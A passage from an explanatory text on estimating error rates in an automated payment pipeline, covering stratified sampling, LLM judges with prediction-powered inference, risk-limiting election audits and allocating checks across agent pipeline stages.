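Most payments are small, so a random sample of 300 will be mostly small payments. Suppose 367 of the passed payments are over $20,000 or go to an account that changed recently, and the other 9,500 are routine. The company can make 150 calls for each group.

Say it finds three wrong payments in the first group and one in the second. Simply adding these up gives 4 out of 300, or 1.3 per cent, which is too high because the sample contains far more risky payments than the month did. The company should scale each group up to its full size:

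367 × 3/150 + 9,500 × 1/150 ≈ 7 + 63 = 70 wrong payments

That is about 0.7 per cent, close to the true rate. The Pali study made the same correction because it had deliberately sampled more of the high-risk translations. Major errors appeared in 6.9 per cent of the sample, and the weighted estimate for the whole collection was 2.9 per cent.

Auditors also use monetary unit sampling, which gives every dollar the same chance of selection. If the month's payments total $40 million, software might pick 300 of those dollars at random, and staff would check the payments that contain them. A $100,000 payment is 25 times as likely to be checked as a $4,000 one. If every checked payment is right, the rule of three applies to the money, so less than about 1 per cent of it, or $400,000, went into wrong payments.

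Under either method, every payment needs some chance of being selected. If the company never checks payments under $500, it can't learn what happens to them by checking more of the larger ones.

### Adding a model's verdicts

A language model could judge all 9,867 payments for much less than the cost of the calls. But its verdicts can't simply replace them, especially when errors are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which deals with counting forbidden posts on a website, explains why. If the true rate is *θ*, the model flags a share *r* of the bad cases and a share *f* of the good ones, then it will report a rate of

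*rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

Suppose the model flags 60 per cent of the wrong payments and 1 per cent of the right ones. If the true rate is 0.68 per cent, it will flag about 1.4 per cent of payments, twice the true rate, and most of its flags will be false alarms. The company can solve the formula for *θ*, but the answer is very sensitive to *f*. If the company thinks *f* is 0.8 per cent instead of 1 per cent, it will get a rate of 1.0 per cent, and if it thinks 1.2 per cent, it will get 0.3 per cent.

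Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a more general way to combine many cheap verdicts with a few trusted labels. The company takes the model's average verdict on the unlabelled cases and subtracts the model's average error on the labelled ones:

*θ̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X̃*ᵢ) − (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*X*ᵢ) − *Y*ᵢ]

Here *f* is the model's verdict, the *X̃*ᵢ are the *N* unlabelled cases, the *X*ᵢ are the *n* labelled ones, and *Y*ᵢ is the true answer. If the model flags too many cases, it should do so by about the same amount in both groups, so the second term cancels the excess. The 95 per cent interval is

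*θ̂* ± 1.96 √(variance of [*f* − *Y*]/*n* + variance of *f*/*N*)

When *N* is large, the interval's width depends mostly on how much the model's errors vary, so a poor model gives a wider interval than a good one but does not bias its centre. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for averages, calling it the "difference estimator".

For example, suppose an agent sorts 10,000 invoices into expense categories, and accountants check a random 400 and find 80 in the wrong category. A judging model flags 104 of the 400 as wrong, including 72 of the 80, so it overstates the agent's error rate by (104 − 80)/400, or 6 percentage points. It also flags 2,400 of the other 9,600, or 25 per cent. The corrected estimate of the agent's error rate is therefore 25 − 6 = 19 per cent.

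| Method | Estimated share in the wrong category | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| Model's verdicts alone | 25% | ±0.9, around the wrong value |
| 400 labels alone | 20% | ±3.9 |
| Prediction-powered | 19% | ±3.2 |
| Prediction-powered, with the best weight | 19% | ±2.7 |

The last row uses a refinement from *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023), which gives the model's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to make the interval as narrow as possible. A weight of 0 leaves the verdicts out, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight here is about 0.65, which makes the estimate as precise as one from more than 800 labels alone.

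The weight matters more when errors are rare. Suppose that among 300 labelled payments, two are wrong and the model flags four, only one of them correctly. The original method then gives a margin of 1.3 points, compared with 0.9 for the labels alone, because the false alarms add more noise than the verdicts remove. With the best weight, about 0.25, using the model reduces the margin as much as roughly 40 extra calls would. All these margins are rough because there are so few errors. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a further limit for small samples: if the data follow a bell curve, even the weighted method helps only when the correlation between verdicts and truth exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2). With 27 labels, this threshold is 0.2.

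Song and colleagues list three assumptions behind the original method:

- The labelled cases are a random sample of all the cases.
- Nobody trained the model on the labelled cases.
- The model has everything it needs to judge every case.

Tuning the judging model's prompt until it does well on the 400 labelled invoices would break the second assumption. The model would then look more accurate on those invoices than on the rest, and the interval would be too narrow. A company with few labelled invoices can divide them into groups and judge each group using a prompt tuned only on the other groups.

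The first assumption fails if some suppliers never answer. Fake suppliers may be the least likely to answer, and Song and colleagues found that when the chance of an answer being missing depends on what the true answer is, every method gives biased results, including the one that uses only labels. If the company can't reach 15 of 300 suppliers, it should also calculate the error rate assuming all 15 payments were wrong.

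### Why a weak judge at best halves the work

The number of labels a judge saves depends on how accurate it is. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge no more accurate than the model it judges can at best halve the number of ground-truth labels needed, even if its verdicts are free and unlimited.

The proof has two parts. If *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, the verdicts can make each label worth at most

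1/(1 − *ρ*²)

labels. Dorner and colleagues then show that *ρ*² can't exceed one half if the judge is wrong at least as often as the model is. For example, suppose an agent gets 50 of every 1,000 cases wrong, and the judge's verdicts are also wrong on 50. The most useful judge of this kind flags all 50 errors plus 50 right answers, so half its flags are false. In that case *ρ*² is about 0.47, and each label is worth 1.9.

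The result applies under these conditions:

- Each case is simply right or wrong, and so is each verdict.
- The company picks the cases to label at random.
- Its method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average.
- The judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers.

A better judge can save more. If it makes half as many mistakes as the agent, the limit rises from two to four. In the expense example, the agent was wrong on 20 per cent of invoices and the judge on only 10 per cent, which is why using the judge could slightly more than double the value of the labels. A judge can have this advantage when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

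In experiments with models from 2024, the gain was often well below a factor of two. On a multiple-choice test with right-or-wrong verdicts, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express its confidence helped slightly. Labelling a larger share of cases in some groups than in others can also help, but Dorner and colleagues found that, at the frontier, adding a judge rarely gained more than a factor of two over using the same groups without one.

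A judge can agree with the truth at a high rate and still give uninformative verdicts or rank models wrongly. If an agent is right 95 per cent of the time, a judge that approves a random 95 per cent of its answers will be right on about 90 per cent of them. A judge that is right 85 per cent of the time can overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, which can reverse the order of two models up to 30 points apart. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for this uneven performance by including the judge's rates of correct and false approval in the estimate, separately for different groups of cases if necessary.

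### How election audits set a risk limit

Election officials face much the same problem as the furniture company. Machines count the votes, and a *risk-limiting audit* tests the reported winner against a sample of paper ballots, which *ClipAudit* (2017) calls the "ground truth" for the election. Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026 (Radcliffe, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, 2026). State officials say 16 states use these audits.

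The audit has four steps:

1. Officials fix the risk limit, for example at 5 per cent.
2. They generate a random number in public and use it to choose ballots. Texas rolled 20 ten-sided dice. Georgia did the same that month to begin a record 20 audits, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026).
3. People read the chosen ballots and compare them with the reported results.
4. If the evidence is strong enough, the audit stops. Otherwise they examine more ballots, if necessary until they have counted them all by hand.

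The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will leave a wrong outcome uncorrected. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) illustrates it with a crude method that needs no sampling. With a risk limit of 5 per cent, officials could roll a 20-sided die and count every ballot by hand unless it showed a 1. If the reported winner had really lost, they would find out 95 per cent of the time. An audit that samples ballots gives the same guarantee with much less counting when the reported winner is right.

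The choice of risk limit depends on how much extra counting a smaller risk is worth. The most efficient audits compare each sampled ballot with the machine's record of it. Suppose the reported margin is 12 percentage points, as it was in the Texas Senate race. Misreading one ballot can change the gap between two candidates by at most two votes, so if the reported winner didn't win, the machines must have misread at least 6 per cent of the ballots. By the rule of three, about 3/0.06 = 50 matching ballots are enough for a 5 per cent limit. A 1 per cent limit takes about 77. With a margin of 0.1 points, the two limits take about 6,000 and 9,200 ballots. Actual audits usually need more, because they allow for a few harmless discrepancies.

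The furniture company can plan its sample in the same way. It might decide to accept the pipeline if fewer than 1 per cent of passed payments are wrong, with at most a 5 per cent risk of accepting a worse one. But it can't keep adding cases until the result looks good. Suppose it plans to accept the pipeline if 300 payments are all correct or, if one of them is wrong, after another 174 correct ones. Checking 300 payments and allowing no errors would meet the 5 per cent limit, as would checking 474 and allowing at most one. But if the company uses both rules, it would accept a pipeline with an error rate of exactly 1 per cent about 7.5 per cent of the time.

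Risk-limiting audits account for this extra risk from the start. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) contrasts them with audits designed only to detect error, which could give the same guarantee only if a single discrepancy led to a hand count of every ballot. For a company that also uses a model's verdicts, *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) provides a version of prediction-powered inference that stays valid no matter when the company stops checking cases.

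### Why the paper has to be trustworthy

In a risk-limiting audit, the "correct" winner is the one a perfect hand count of the paper would show. If somebody has replaced a box of ballots, the audit can confirm the wrong winner. The same can happen if a voting machine prints the wrong choice and the voter doesn't notice. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* therefore recommends a "compliance audit" first, to check whether the paper is reliable enough to determine who won.

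Joe Oltmann, a podcaster who has promoted disputed claims about the 2020 election, was among the critics of the Texas audit who wanted more than a sample. He called for a hand count of the whole race and the publication of every chain-of-custody record. If the paper ballots are sound, a full count would add little to a good sample when the margin is 12 points. The custody records matter more because they help establish whether the ballots are sound, which even a full count can't do.

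Verified Voting's *What is a risk-limiting audit?* stresses that people examine the ballots themselves instead of rescanning them. For the furniture company, the old contract with the supplier's telephone number plays the role of the ballots. Comparing the sampled payments with the supplier file again would be like rescanning the ballots. If a thief has replaced the number in the contract, calling all 9,867 suppliers would produce the same false answers as calling 300, so the company should first find out where each number came from and who could have changed it.

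### Dividing a budget between stages

A company also has to decide which stages of its pipeline deserve the expensive checks. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, study this with a simple mathematical model. Each piece of work is either right or corrupted. At every stage, an agent introduces a new error with probability *g*. If the work was already corrupted, a check catches this with probability *ρ*. If a share *m* of the work entering a stage is corrupted, the share leaving it is

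*g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *ρ*)*m*

The table shows the result when the first input is right and each stage introduces errors 10 per cent of the time.

| Stages | Corrupted with no checks | Checks catch 20% | Checks catch 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| 25 | 92.8% | 35.7% | 15.6% |

In a long pipeline, the share of corrupted work settles at *g*/(*g* + *ρ* − *gρ*). Even with perfect checks, the share would be 10 per cent, because the checks catch only inherited errors and the last agent can still introduce a new one.

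The model also gives a rule for when a better check is worth its price. If *μ* is the share of incoming work that is corrupted, the better check pays for itself when

extra cost ≤ loss per error × (1 − *g*) × *μ* × (extra share of errors caught)

Suppose a call costs $15 in staff time, exposes 90 per cent of wrong payments and introduces no errors. The table shows the results of applying the rule to the payments that passed.

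| Passed payments | Number | Wrong | Loss per wrong payment | Loss avoided per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To recently changed accounts | 50 | 5 | $8,000 | $720 |
| Others over $20,000 | 317 | 3 | $40,000 | $341 |
| All the rest | 9,500 | 59 | $2,000 | $11 |

Calls about the first two groups are well worth making, but calls about the third cost more than they save. If the company can afford 400 calls, the rule assigns 367 to the first two groups. But the counts in the "wrong" column are estimated from samples, and the remaining 33 calls would be a poor sample of the third group. If the number of wrong payments there rose from 59 to 300, the company would still have about a one-in-three chance of finding none of them in 33 calls. The company should reserve some of its budget for measuring errors, even where each call costs more than it saves.

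Anand and Singh also consider a cheap check that sometimes degrades without warning, such as a test that runs on a faulty tool. The controller can switch to another check when a noisy signal suggests that this has happened. In their most favourable simulation, switching reduced the corrupted share from 18.3 to 13.7 per cent for the same spending. Switching did not help when the signal was uninformative or when the same check was best whether or not the cheap one had degraded.

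All of this depends on the strong assumptions that work can't be partly wrong, that agents' errors are independent, and that checking now doesn't change later errors. Anand and Singh set the costs and catch rates by hand, and say that their simulations are not evidence about deployed systems. They also don't work out how best to divide a fixed budget among different roles, so ranking calls by the loss they avoid is a reasonable way to apply their rule but may not be the best one.

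The furniture company is most likely to be misled by assuming that its checks are independent. A second comparison with the supplier file would catch only about 7 of the 67 wrong payments that the first one missed. For each check, the company should use the share of *remaining* errors it catches, which can be measured only on payments that have already passed the other checks.

### When to sample again

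A sample is evidence about the pipeline that produced it, so the company needs a new one after any change that could affect the error rate:

- **A different model, prompt or tool.** *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of language models as judges, warns that providers sometimes update the models they host without telling anyone. The company may not know that its reviewer has changed.
- **A different source.** A new invoice format or an import of old supplier records can bring in errors that the earlier sample never contained.
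- **Different suppliers.** A hundred new suppliers may make different mistakes from the old ones, and nobody has confirmed their accounts.

Small samples between these changes can reveal unannounced ones. In the earlier example of a fraud ring, the share of passed payments that were wrong rose from about 0.6 per cent in March to 6.25 per cent in April, while the pipeline's own counts stayed the same. Suppose the company calls about 50 random passed payments each month and investigates if two or more are wrong. The chance of an investigation would have been 83 per cent in April and only 4 per cent in March. The calls take 12.5 hours a month. A company that wants to watch results as they arrive can also use Csillag and colleagues' method to detect when an error rate changes.

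If the company relies on a judging model, it should measure the judge's mistakes again at the same time. An old correction may no longer be accurate, as happened with the panel in *JuryProbe* when the false claims changed.

The company also needs to sample again when someone might be adapting to its checks. A thief who learns that it calls about every payment over $20,000 can send invoices for $19,900. The error rate among large payments will look low, and only the random calls about smaller ones can expose the fraud. A dishonest employee who knows which payments are in the sample can tamper only with the others. The company should therefore draw the sample after the pipeline has approved the payments, using random numbers that neither its staff nor its agents could predict.
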